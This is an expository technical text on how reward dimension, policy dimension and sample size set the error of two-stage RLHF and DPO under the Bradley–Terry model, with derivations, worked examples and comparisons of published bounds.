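# How reward dimension and policy dimension set the error of learning from human preferences

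## Learning a policy from pairwise comparisons, in one stage or two

Learning from human preferences means training a system, usually a language model, on people's judgments about which of two outputs is better. Developers use it because many qualities of a good answer, such as helpfulness or tact, are hard to write down as a formula, and people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Training produces a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question.

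In two-stage reinforcement learning from human feedback (two-stage RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to the comparisons, which gives each answer a numerical score, and then adjust the policy so that its answers score highly. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they fit the policy to the comparisons in one stage, without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method as a simpler and more stable alternative to reinforcement learning.

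*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2026) proves that one-stage and two-stage learning reach the same optimal policy when data is unlimited and the models are sufficiently rich. With a limited number of human labels, the two can reach policies of different quality. The size of the difference depends largely on the number of features in the reward model and the number in the policy. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal et al., 2024) works out this dependence for a simple class of models, which the following pages set up.

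### Prompts, responses and comparisons

A prompt, x, is the text a user gives the model, and a response, y, is the complete text the model returns. A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label recording which response a person preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the information might be out of date. The annotator preferred the second answer. The label records only this preference, without a score, a reason, or a measure of how much better the answer was.

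The number of labeled comparisons is n. Prompts come from a fixed distribution, and the theory treats each prompt as a separate problem in which the policy makes a single choice, the whole response. This setting, called a contextual bandit, leaves out conversations in which one answer changes what the user asks next.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from such labels one needs an assumption about how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also underlies the Elo ratings of chess players. It supposes that every response has a hidden true reward r(x, y), and that the probability of a person preferring y to y′ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

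P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns the difference between two responses' rewards into the probability that the first is preferred. Equal rewards give 1/2. Nika and colleagues let rewards range from 0 to 1, so the largest possible difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. Even a response with the highest possible reward therefore loses to one with the lowest in about 27 comparisons out of 100, so a single label is weak evidence and a learner needs many of them.

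The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change any probability. Comparisons can therefore show that one answer's reward is 0.3 higher than another's, but not whether the two rewards are 0.2 and 0.5 or 0.6 and 0.9.

The Bradley–Terry model can also be false. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, study the condition it imposes on any three responses. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of a preference, log(p / (1 − p)), equal the reward difference, so the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 60% of the time. The odds are 1.5 in each case, so the odds of A over C must be 2.25, a preference rate of 69%. If the actual rate is 90%, no reward function, however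 many parameters it has, fits all three rates, even though people rank the responses in a consistent order. The bounds of Nika and colleagues assume Bradley–Terry, so they apply to real annotators only as far as it holds.

### Linear rewards and log-linear policies

A linear reward model scores a response by a weighted sum of its features:

r_ω(x, y) = ω · φ(x, y).

Here φ(x, y) is a list of d_R numbers, called features, that describe the response given the prompt, and ω is a list of d_R weights to learn. The number d_R is the reward dimension. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, describe getting these features from a pretrained language model by removing its final layer and using that layer's inputs. Liu and colleagues count 768 of them in the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3. The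 theory assumes that the features are fixed and only the weights are learned. In practice, developers usually train the whole network, which changes the features too, so d_R is at best a rough measure of the model's complexity.

A log-linear policy has a weighted sum of features too, but converts it into probabilities:

π_θ(y | x) = exp(θ · ψ(x, y)) / Σ_y′ exp(θ · ψ(x, y′)).

The sum in the denominator runs over all possible responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. The list ψ(x, y) has d_P entries, where d_P is the policy dimension. The features in φ and ψ can be different, and so can their number. Shi and colleagues cite a case in which the reward model had 6 billion parameters and the policy had 175 billion.

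A true reward is realizable if some ω reproduces it exactly, and an optimal policy is realizable if some θ does. Each feature vector must have length at most 1, and the lengths of ω and θ must be below constants F and B, respectively.

### The regularized objective and its optimum

A policy that simply maximized a learned reward would drift toward whatever responses the reward model overrates. Developers therefore penalize departure from a reference policy μ, usually the model as it stood before preference training. The regularized objective is the average over prompts of

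The KL-regularized expected reward of a policy π at x is Σ_y π(y | x) r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ μ), where KL(π ‖ μ) = Σ_y π(y | x) log(π(y | x) / μ(y | x)).

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π moves probability to responses that μ rarely gives. The temperature β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization.

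If the policy can be any probability distribution, this objective has an exact solution, and a few lines of algebra are enough to find it. Fix one prompt and leave x out of the notation. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward and the penalty combine into a single sum:

−β Σ_y π(y) log[ π(y) / (μ(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ].

The quantity μ(y) exp(r(y)/β) is not yet a probability distribution, because it need not add up to one. Dividing by its total, Z = Σ_y μ(y) exp(r(y)/β), makes it one:

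π_β(y) = μ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting Z π_β(y) into the sum turns the objective into

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_β).

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so π_β is the unique best policy. It is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward over β. At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies a response's probability relative to another's by e, about 2.7, and an advantage of 1, the full reward range, multiplies it by about 22,000. At β = 0.5, an advantage of 1 multiplies it by only 7.4.

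### From the optimum to the DPO loss

The formula for π_β can also be read backwards, as a formula for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_β(y | x) / μ(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

For a language model Z(x) is hopeless to compute, because it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for all responses to one prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two of them. In the subtraction Z(x) cancels:

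P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ( β log(π_β(y | x) / μ(y | x)) − β log(π_β(y′ | x) / μ(y′ | x)) ).

The probability of a human label now depends on the optimal policy and the reference policy alone. To obtain DPO, replace the unknown π_β by a policy π_θ with adjustable weights and choose the weights that make the observed labels most probable. Writing y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss to minimize is the average over the n comparisons of

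−log σ( β log(π_θ(y⁺ | x) / μ(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π_θ(y⁻ | x) / μ(y⁻ | x)) ).

The policy's implicit reward, β log(π_θ(y | x) / μ(y | x)), measures change relative to μ. As Wills and colleagues point out, a policy can have a higher implicit reward for y than for y′ and still give y′ the greater probability if μ strongly favored y′.

### Two logistic regressions

With linear rewards and log-linear policies, both routes start with a logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum. For comparison i, let Δφ_i be the reward features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one, and let Δψ_i be the same difference in policy features. The losses are

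two-stage RLHF, reward stage: −(1/n) Σ_i log σ( ω · Δφ_i )

DPO minimizes −(1/n) Σ_i log σ( β θ · Δψ_i − β J_i ) over θ, where J_i = log( μ(y_i⁺ | x_i) / μ(y_i⁻ | x_i) ).

The offset J_i is a known number, the log-ratio of the two responses' probabilities under the reference policy. Nika and colleagues omit the factor β from J_i, but the derivation requires it.

If the reference policy is itself log-linear, with weights θ_μ, the offset disappears. In that case J_i = θ_μ · Δψ_i, and with the new variable v = β(θ − θ_μ) the DPO loss becomes

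−(1/n) Σ_i log σ( v · Δψ_i ).

For log-linear policies, the DPO loss has the same form as the reward-stage loss, with ψ in place of φ, so DPO is reward learning on the policy's features. DPO needs no separate optimization stage, because θ = θ_μ + v/β already gives the regularized optimum for the reward v · ψ(x, y).

| | Two-stage RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fitted to the n comparisons | ω, with d_R entries | θ (equivalently v), with d_P entries |
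| Input to the regression | Δφ_i | Δψ_i |
| Work after the regression | Maximize the regularized objective under the learned reward, on m prompts without labels | None |

The m prompts need no human judgment, because the learned reward model scores whatever responses the policy produces.

The change of variable also shows when a linear reward model and a log-linear policy model can both be correct. If every reward feature is a linear combination of policy features, then a linear reward can be written as v · ψ for some v, and the regularized optimum is log-linear with weights θ_μ + v/β. Nika and colleagues prove a lemma to this effect and use it in their analysis of DPO. The weights grow as β shrinks, so a small temperature requires a large bound B on their length.

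### How far a learned policy falls short

Write V(π) for the average true reward of a policy's responses, and let π_max be the policy that always gives the response with the highest true reward. The suboptimality gap is

G(π) = V(π_max) − V(π).

This is the quantity of interest in the end, but neither route targets it directly. Both aim at the regularized objective V_β(π) = V(π) − β KL(π ‖ μ), where the KL divergence is now an average over prompts. The regularized gap measures the shortfall on that objective:

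G_β(π) = V_β(π_β) − V_β(π) = β KL(π ‖ π_β).

The last equality holds because the objective equals a constant minus β KL(π ‖ π_β), as the derivation of the optimum showed. The regularized gap is therefore β times the KL divergence of the learned policy from the ideal regularized one.

The regularization bias is what remains: D(π) = G(π) − G_β(π). Nika and colleagues bound it from both sides:

β KL(π_β ‖ μ) − β KL(π ‖ μ) ≤ D(π) ≤ β KL(π_max ‖ μ) − β KL(π ‖ μ).

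Substituting the definitions gives D(π) = V(π_max) − V_β(π_β) − β KL(π ‖ μ). The upper bound follows because π_β maximizes the regularized objective, so V_β(π_β) ≥ V_β(π_max). The lower bound follows because π_max maximizes the unregularized reward, so V(π_max) ≥ V(π_β).

For example, suppose there is one prompt with two responses, whose rewards are 1 and 0, and μ gives each response probability 1/2. At β = 0.5, the regularized optimum gives the better response probability 0.88. A learner that finds this policy exactly has a regularized gap of zero but still loses 0.12 of true reward, entirely because of bias. At β = 0.1, the loss falls below 0.0001.

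The bias is harder to control with language models because μ spreads its probability over an enormous number of responses. If the best response to a typical prompt has probability one in a million under μ, then KL(π_max ‖ μ) is about 13.8, and at β = 0.1 the first term of the upper bound is 1.4, more than the whole range of the reward. The bound is of little use unless the learned policy is comparably far from μ. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the divergence has no general upper limit, and they assume that the policies are reasonably close together.

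### Finite-sample bounds and minimax lower bounds

A finite-sample bound limits the error after n observations, with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, after n tosses of a coin, with probability at least 1 − δ, the observed share of heads lies within √(log(2/δ) / (2n)) of the true probability of heads. For 10,000 tosses and δ = 0.05, this margin is about 0.014. Solving the formula for n gives a sample complexity, the number of observations that suffices for a given accuracy. At the same δ, about 18,400 tosses suffice for an error of at most 0.01.

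Older theory mostly described what happens as n goes to infinity while the size of the problem stays fixed. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that such asymptotic results give little guidance when the problem is very large. Their objection applies here, because a model may have thousands of features and we want to know how the error depends on their number.

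Upper bounds alone cannot settle a comparison between two methods, because the weaker bound may only reflect a looser proof. A minimax lower bound shows that every learner has at least a certain error on some problem in a class. In the coin example, suppose the true probability of heads is either 0.500 or 0.505. In 10,000 tosses, the expected number of heads is 5,000 or 5,050, and the count typically varies by about 50 by chance. Even the best rule for telling the two coins apart is wrong about 31% of the time, so no estimator can reliably achieve an error much smaller than 1/√n. Zhu and colleagues prove a minimax lower bound of order √(d/n) for policies learned from comparisons with d-feature linear rewards.

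Theorists write a rate with the symbol Θ when the upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant factor. A tilde over the symbol means that they have also dropped logarithmic factors. The rate describes how the error scales with d_R, d_P and n. It does not predict the error in a particular application, because the constants may be large and the worst problem in the class may be much harder than the one at hand.

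### A running example

In the calculations that follow, the true reward lies between 0 and 1 and is a weighted sum of ten attributes of the response, such as factual accuracy, conciseness and tone, so d_R = 10. The policy has those ten features and 990 others, so d_P = 1,000. The other features describe things like topic, vocabulary and sentence structure, which the reference policy needs to write fluent text but which have no effect on the reward. There are n = 10,000 labeled comparisons, or 1,000 per reward feature and 10 per policy feature.

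The reference policy μ is log-linear in the 1,000 features, which include the ten reward features. Both models are therefore realizable, meaning that the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy class contains the regularized optimum. The optimum's weights differ from those of μ in only ten places, but someone fitting the policy by DPO does not know which ten and has to estimate all 1,000.

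Ten attributes is an assumption, but not a far-fetched one. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) sorts the reasons behind human choices into five dimensions (style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness), each with five sub-features. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) uses 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two models, to infer categories such as a preference for concise answers. In both papers, the reasons are a language model's guesses based on the choices people made. These results make it plausible that a short list of attributes describes what people respond to, but they don't show whether the true reward is a weighted sum of those attributes.

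For realizable models like these, Nika and colleagues derive an error, apart from the bias D, of order √(d_R/n) for two-stage RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO.

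## The reward-learning stage and its dependence on reward dimension

The √(d_R/n) in the bound for two-stage RLHF comes from the reward stage. Label noise leaves some error in each fitted weight, so the total error grows with the number of weights. Policy optimization then uses the fitted reward, so errors in that reward limit how good the resulting policy can be.

### Fitting the weights by maximum likelihood

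The reward stage chooses its weights ω̂ by maximum likelihood, that is, by minimizing its loss over weight vectors of length at most F. Let ω* be the true weights and e = ω̂ − ω* the error. The length of e is a poor measure of how wrong the fitted reward is, because the data may say a lot about some features and little about others. A better measure uses the covariance matrix of the feature differences:

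M = (1/n) Σ_i Δφ_i Δφ_iᵀ, ‖e‖²_M = e · M e = (1/n) Σ_i (e · Δφ_i)².

The quantity e · Δφ_i is the error in the predicted reward difference for pair i, so the data-weighted norm ‖e‖_M is the root-mean-square of these errors over the pairs that people compared. If the true difference for a pair is 0.30 and the fitted one is 0.35, the error for that pair is 0.05.

Zhu and colleagues prove a bound on this norm. We assume for now that M is invertible, which requires that the compared pairs, taken together, differ in every feature direction.

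The proof starts from the curvature of the loss. The second derivative of −log σ(z) is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is 1/4 at z = 0 and falls toward zero as z grows in either direction. Let S_R be its smallest value over all the reward differences that the model allows. Then moving away from ω* by e raises the loss by at least (S_R/2)‖e‖²_M, apart from a linear term g · e, where g is the gradient of the loss at ω*. Because ω̂ minimizes the loss, its loss is no higher than that of ω*, so

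(S_R/2) ‖e‖²_M ≤ −g · e ≤ ‖g‖_{M⁻¹} ‖e‖_M.

The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and ‖g‖²_{M⁻¹} means g · M⁻¹ g. Dividing by ‖e‖_M gives ‖e‖_M ≤ (2/S_R) ‖g‖_{M⁻¹}.

The gradient at the true weights consists entirely of label noise. Let z_i be the feature difference of pair i in the order in which the annotator saw the two responses, let p_i be the true probability of preferring the first, and let ℓ_i be 1 if the annotator did prefer it and 0 otherwise. Then

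g = −(1/n) Σ_i (ℓ_i − p_i) z_i.

Each ℓ_i − p_i averages to zero and has variance p_i(1 − p_i), at most 1/4. If the labels are independent of one another, the cross terms vanish on average, and the mean of ‖g‖²_{M⁻¹} is at most

(1/(4n²)) Σ_i z_i · M⁻¹ z_i = d_R/(4n).

The dimension enters in this last equality. Multiplying by M⁻¹ rescales the features so that each of the d_R directions has an average squared difference of exactly 1. The n terms of the sum therefore average d_R, whatever the features are. Combining the two results, the mean of ‖e‖²_M is at most

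d_R / (S_R² n).

The squared error is thus of order d_R/n and its square root of order √(d_R/n). Zhu and colleagues replace the average by a concentration inequality and obtain, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖e‖_{M+λI} ≤ C √( (d_R + log(1/δ)) / (S_R² n) + λF² ),

where C is a universal constant. Adding a small number λ to the diagonal of M keeps the matrix invertible when the data never vary some feature. The cost is the term λF², since e can have length up to 2F. A λ of order (d_R + log(1/δ)) / (S_R² F² n) keeps that cost at the size of the other term.

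Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, had already proved such a bound for the case where each of d items has its own score. They also proved that no estimator can do better than order d/n, so a tighter analysis could not remove the dependence on dimension. Under their noise models, asking people for numerical scores instead of comparisons changes the error only by a constant factor.

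These results assume that the labels are independent, but Liu and colleagues point out that developers often collect comparisons adaptively and from annotators who differ from one another. The results also assume that the reward is linear in the weights. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues get an additional error term that does not shrink as n grows, and they leave open how to remove it.

### The curvature constant

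Feature vectors have length at most 1, so two of them differ by at most 2, and a reward difference is at most 2F in size. The curvature at that extreme is

S_R = 1 / (2 + e^(2F) + e^(−2F)).

Zhu and colleagues state their lemma with F instead of 2F, but their proof uses 2F, and so do Nika and colleagues. For F = 1, the denominator is 2 + 7.389 + 0.135 = 9.52, so S_R is about 0.105. For F = 3, it is 2 + 403.43 + 0.002 = 405.4, so S_R is about 0.0025. The table shows how this change in S_R affects the bound in the running example, where d_R = 10, n = 10,000 and √(d_R/n) is 0.032.

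| Bound on weights, F | S_R | 1/S_R | √(d_R/n) / S_R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 9.5 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 57 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 405 | 12.8 |

True rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a bound of 12.8 on the typical error of a reward difference is uninformative. If some response has a reward of 1, the bound F must be at least 1, because the reward ω · φ is at most F.

The exponential growth reflects a real difficulty in estimating large reward differences from preferences. When one response is much better than another, nearly every annotator prefers it, so the labels give little information about how much better it is. With a reward difference of 6, the worse response wins about once in 404 comparisons, and with a difference of 7, about once in 1,098. Telling these apart takes thousands of labels, while a few dozen can separate a difference of 0 (50% wins) from a difference of 1 (73%).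 *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the exponential factors in earlier bounds for online learning to this flat part of the sigmoid. Its algorithm collects new labels during training and regularly updates the policy that supplies the second response of each pair, so that the second response does not lose every comparison. The number of labels needed then grows only polynomially with the reward range.

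When rewards lie between 0 and 1, however, S_R is looser than necessary. Two such rewards differ by at most 1, so the curvature is at least σ(1)(1 − σ(1)), about 0.197, whatever F is. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) uses this fact, with the slightly smaller constant 1/(2e), to get a bound with no factor exponential in the weights. Nika and colleagues also restrict their reward class to this range, so they could replace S_R with 0.197. The last column of the table would then be 0.16 in every row.

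The likely error is even smaller than 0.16. In classical large-sample theory, the covariance of ω̂ is the inverse of the loss's second-derivative matrix, divided by n. With curvatures between 0.197 and 0.25, the mean of ‖e‖²_M lies between 4d_R/n and 5.1d_R/n, so the typical error in the running example is between 0.063 and 0.071. The proof gives a larger number because it divides the squared error by the curvature twice, while the large-sample formula divides once.

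Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, determine when large weights increase the error. They measure error by excess risk, which is how far the fitted model's average loss on new data exceeds the lowest possible. For normally distributed features, they prove an excess risk of order d/n, with no factor for the length of the weight vector, provided n exceeds a constant times that length times d. For less regular features, an exponential factor can be unavoidable, even when extreme feature values are rare. S_R therefore covers the worst arrangement of features, and the error on a typical dataset may be much smaller.

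### From reward error to policy error

Theorem 4.1 of Nika and colleagues turns the error in the reward into a bound on the suboptimality gap. Let r̂ be the fitted reward, π̂ the policy that the second stage produces, and π_β the regularized optimum for the true reward. By definition G(π̂) = D(π̂) + G_β(π̂), so the task is to bound the regularized gap. Write V̂_β for the regularized objective with r̂ in place of the true reward. Adding and subtracting the same quantities splits the gap into three differences:

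G_β(π̂) = [V_β(π_β) − V̂_β(π_β)] (how far r̂ underrates the optimum)

+ [V̂_β(π_β) − V̂_β(π̂)] (how far the optimum beats π̂ on the fitted reward)

+ [V̂_β(π̂) − V_β(π̂)] (how far r̂ overrates π̂).

The middle difference is zero or negative if the second stage is exact, because π̂ then maximizes V̂_β and π_β cannot have a higher value. Nika and colleagues maximize the objective on a sample of prompts in the second stage, which adds an error that the next section examines.

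The policy dimension also drops out at this step. The difficulty of finding a good policy could add error only through the comparison of π_β with π̂ on the fitted reward, and exact optimization prevents this whether the policy has 1,000 features or a million. The argument does require the policy class to contain the regularized optimum for r̂, as it does in the running example.

The other two differences each compare two objectives on the same policy, so the KL penalties cancel. What remains is

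Σ_x ρ(x) Σ_y (π_β(y | x) − π̂(y | x)) (r(x, y) − r̂(x, y)),

where ρ(x) is the probability of prompt x. A reward error that is the same for all responses to a prompt has no effect on this sum, because the probabilities of each policy add up to one. The constants that comparisons cannot determine are therefore harmless here as well.

With linear rewards, r − r̂ equals −e · φ. Let u be the average feature vector of responses from π_β minus the average for π̂. The sum becomes −e · u, a product of two vectors with d_R entries each. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz again, this time with the matrix M + λI, gives

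−e · u ≤ ‖e‖_{M+λI} ‖u‖_{(M+λI)⁻¹} ≤ ‖e‖_{M+λI} · Λ_R · 2.

The 2 is the largest possible length of u. The coverage constant Λ_R is one over the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of M + λI, meaning the smallest average squared difference along any direction of feature space. It converts an error measured on the compared pairs into an error on the responses that the two policies give, which may differ in ways that annotators rarely saw. Substituting the bound on e gives the theorem, in which Nika and colleagues write log(6/δ) to allow for several sources of chance error:

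G(π̂) = D(π̂) + Θ( Λ_R √( (d_R + log(6/δ)) / (S_R² n) + λF² ) ).

Ignoring constants and the logarithm, the second term is Λ_R √(d_R/n). The temperature β does not appear in it, so under exact optimization a developer can lower β to reduce the bias D without increasing this term.

For the running example, √(10/10,000) is 0.032, or about 3% of the reward range. Four times as many labels would halve this to 0.016, and twice as many reward features would raise it to 0.045. Including the logarithm at δ = 0.05 raises the original 0.032 to 0.038. These numbers set Λ_R, S_R and the universal constant to 1, so they show how the error scales but do not predict its size. Λ_R can itself grow with the number of features.

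Zhu and colleagues illustrate the effect of poor coverage with an example that has one prompt and four possible responses, whose features and true rewards are as follows.

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

The dataset contains n − 1 comparisons of A with B, which reveal the weight of the second feature, and one comparison of B with C, which is the only evidence about the weight of the first. The annotator prefers B to C with probability 0.27. When this happens, maximum likelihood gives the first feature a positive weight, and a policy that picks the response with the highest fitted reward chooses A or B, losing at least 1 compared with D. The average loss stays above 0.1 however large n is.

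This is consistent with the theorem, because the smallest eigenvalue of M over the two features that vary is 1/n, so Λ_R is √n and Λ_R √(d_R/n) does not shrink as n grows. With 10,000 comparisons it is 100 × √(2/10,000), about 1.4, which is more than the whole range of rewards in the example.

Zhu and colleagues avoid the failure with a pessimistic rule, which rates each policy by the lowest value consistent with the data. The rule discounts A and B because there is little evidence for them, and its error falls as 1/√n. Both methods use the same fitted weights. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, each repeated 100 times, the error of those weights in the data-weighted norm fell, but only the pessimistic policy improved. The KL penalty in two-stage RLHF is a milder safeguard of the same kind, because it discourages responses that the reference policy rarely gives.

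### The lower bound

Nika and colleagues take the lower bound in their Θ result from Theorem 3.10 of Zhu and colleagues. When d > 6, the coverage constant Λ is at least 2, and n is at least a constant times dΛ², every learning rule has an expected suboptimality gap of at least a constant times Λ √(d/n) on some problem in the class.

The proof uses a family of problems with d/3 prompts and three responses each. At every prompt, one response has a known reward of zero, a second has a small positive reward, and a third is either slightly better or slightly worse than the second, independently of the other prompts. The learner has to decide which at each prompt. A fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons involve the uncertain third response. For d = 9, Λ = 2 and n = 10,000, there are three prompts with about 1,667 such comparisons each. The standard error of the uncertain reward is then about 2/√1,667,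 or 0.049, and the learner can do little better than guess when the difference is much smaller than that. For d = 90, there are 30 prompts with about 167 comparisons each, and the standard error is √10 times larger, about 0.155. The same number of labels provides less evidence about each unknown when there are more of them, so no algorithm can avoid the dependence on √d in this family.

Many problems in the class are far easier than the theorem's worst case. If two responses to a prompt have rewards of 1 and 0, the better one has about a one-in-a-million chance of not winning a majority of 100 comparisons. For such a problem the error falls exponentially with n, much faster than 1/√n. The running example could be easy or hard, depending on how close the best responses are in reward.

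The lower bound also matches Theorem 4.1 less closely than the Θ notation implies. Zhu and colleagues' Λ measures how well the data cover the average features of the optimal policy, while Λ_R measures coverage of the worst direction. In their hard family, the smallest eigenvalue of M over the features in use is 6/(dΛ²), so Λ_R equals Λ √(d/6). Their lower bound of order Λ √(d/n) is therefore only of order Λ_R/√n, a factor of √d below the upper bound of Nika and colleagues. This proves that the error can grow as √d when coverage of the optimal policy is fixed, but not that Λ_R √(d_R/n) is the best possible bound.

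Another problem is that Nika and colleagues apply the theorem with the optimal policy as the reference policy μ, which removes the regularization bias from the upper bound. Two-stage RLHF starts from μ, so if μ always gives the best response, reweighting it by any fitted reward leaves it unchanged and the gap is zero. The lower bound does apply if μ is the same for every problem in the family and so contains no information about which one the learner faces. It then bounds the total gap G, including the bias D, from below. It bounds the reward-learning term by itself only when β is small enough for D to be negligible.

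## The policy-optimization stage and its sample size

The Λ_R √(d_R/n) bound for two-stage RLHF assumes that the second stage maximizes the regularized objective exactly, over the whole distribution of prompts. A developer has only m sampled prompts and maximizes the average over those. The resulting policy may do worse on prompts outside the sample, and because its d_P weights are fitted to that sample, the bound can again depend on the policy dimension.

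### What the second stage uses

For each prompt, the current policy generates one or more responses, and the reward model scores them without human labels. A gradient step then raises the probability of responses that score well after the KL penalty, and the cycle repeats many times. This stage uses prompts, generated responses and computing time. *It Takes Two* (2024) describes the usual practice as using three datasets: one for the supervised training that produces the reference policy, one of human preferences for the reward model, and one for reinforcement learning.

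The responses are a sample too, because nobody can sum over every possible response to a prompt. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the error from both kinds of sampling. For a fixed policy, m prompts and K responses per prompt, the estimated objective differs from its expected value by at most

(1 + 2βτ) ( √(log(4/δ) / (2m)) + √(log(4/δ) / (2mK)) ).

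Here τ is the limit at which the algorithm clips each sampled log-ratio log(π/μ), a common way to keep rare extreme values from destabilizing training. Clipping also biases the objective slightly, however much data is used. The first square root does not contain K, so extra responses per prompt cannot make up for too few prompts. With 40,000 responses in total and δ = 0.05, the sum of the two roots is 0.022 for four responses to each of 10,000 prompts and 0.015 for one response to each of 40,000 prompts. According to Tang and colleagues, one response per prompt minimizes this bound unless processing a prompt takes more compute than generating a response. A finer calculation based on variances favors more responses per prompt when rewards vary a lot among responses to the same prompt.

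### One dataset for both stages

Nika and colleagues write the second stage as an average over the prompts in the comparison dataset, so m equals n. They do this only for simplicity (Remark 5.2). The guarantees require independent data in the two stages, so they recommend splitting the dataset into two batches, which leaves the order of the bound in n unchanged. In the running example, an even split would leave 5,000 comparisons for the reward model and raise √(d_R/n) from 0.032 to 0.045. A developer can avoid this increase by using all the comparisons for the reward stage and collecting fresh, unlabeled prompts for the second.

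Independent prompts solve only part of the problem, however. Write V̂_m(π) for the regularized objective under the fitted reward r̂, averaged over the m prompts, and V̂_β(π) for the same objective over the whole prompt distribution. Let π° be the policy that maximizes V̂_β, and π̂ the policy that maximizes V̂_m. The second stage loses V̂_β(π°) − V̂_β(π̂), which equals

[V̂_β(π°) − V̂_m(π°)] + [V̂_m(π°) − V̂_m(π̂)] + [V̂_m(π̂) − V̂_β(π̂)].

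The middle bracket is zero or negative because π̂ maximizes V̂_m. In Lemma A.2, Nika and colleagues bound the other two brackets with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities is likely to be from its expected value. The margin for coin tosses given earlier comes from the same inequality.

The step is valid for π° if the prompts are independent of r̂, because π° does not depend on which prompts the developer drew. The value of π° at a prompt x is β log Σ_y μ(y | x) exp(r̂(x, y)/β), which lies between 0 and 1 when the rewards do. The margin for 10,000 prompts is therefore 0.014, the same as for 10,000 coin tosses.

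The step fails for π̂ because the second stage chose π̂ for its high average on these same prompts. Suppose someone tosses 1,000 fair coins 100 times each. By Hoeffding's inequality, any given coin's share of heads is within 0.14 of one half with probability at least 0.95. But the coin with the most heads will typically show about 66%, which overestimates its chance of heads by about 0.16. Splitting the data between the two stages does not help, since the second stage still selects and evaluates its policy on the same prompts.

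### A bound that holds for every policy at once

The standard remedy is a uniform bound over all the policies that the second stage might choose. For log-linear policies, deriving this bound takes three steps.

Suppose that π° is also log-linear, with weights θ°, and that θ and θ° have length at most B. The value of a policy π_θ at prompt x is the value of π° minus β KL(π_θ ‖ π°) at that prompt. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so the log-ratio of the two policies is at most 2‖θ − θ°‖ ≤ 4B. The value at each prompt therefore lies in an interval of length L = 1 + 4βB.

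Next, replace the infinite set of policies by a finite one. A ball of radius B in d_P dimensions contains a grid of at most (3B/ε)^(d_P) points such that every θ in the ball is within ε of some grid point. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to every grid point, with the failure probability δ shared among them, gives a margin of

L √( (d_P log(3B/ε) + log(2/δ)) / (2m) ).

The policy dimension enters here, because the number of grid points is exponential in d_P and the inequality depends on its logarithm.

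The last step extends the result to policies between grid points. The gradient of the value with respect to θ is β Cov(ψ)(θ° − θ), where Cov(ψ) is the covariance matrix of the policy features over responses drawn from π_θ. Its length is at most 2βB. With ε = 1/√m, moving to the nearest grid point changes the sample average and the expected value by at most 2βB/√m each, or 4βB/√m together. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the whole margin is of order

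√(d_P/m).

The bound of Nika and colleagues lacks this term, and its margin for π̂ does not depend on d_P. The margin does contain log Y, where Y is the number of possible responses. For a response of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, log Y is about 1,080. The argument above shows that log Y is unnecessary.

Tang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different method. Their bound for policies chosen from the data adds KL(Q ‖ P) to log(8/δ) inside the square roots. P is a probability distribution over policies that the developer fixes before seeing the prompts, and Q is the distribution after training. If training only selects one of M saved versions of a model, the extra term is log M, so choosing among 100 versions increases the sampling error by about 38%. For policies found by stochastic gradient descent, their estimate of KL(Q ‖ P) includes a sum over all the policy's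 weights, so it generally grows with the number of weights.

### When the policy class contains the optimum

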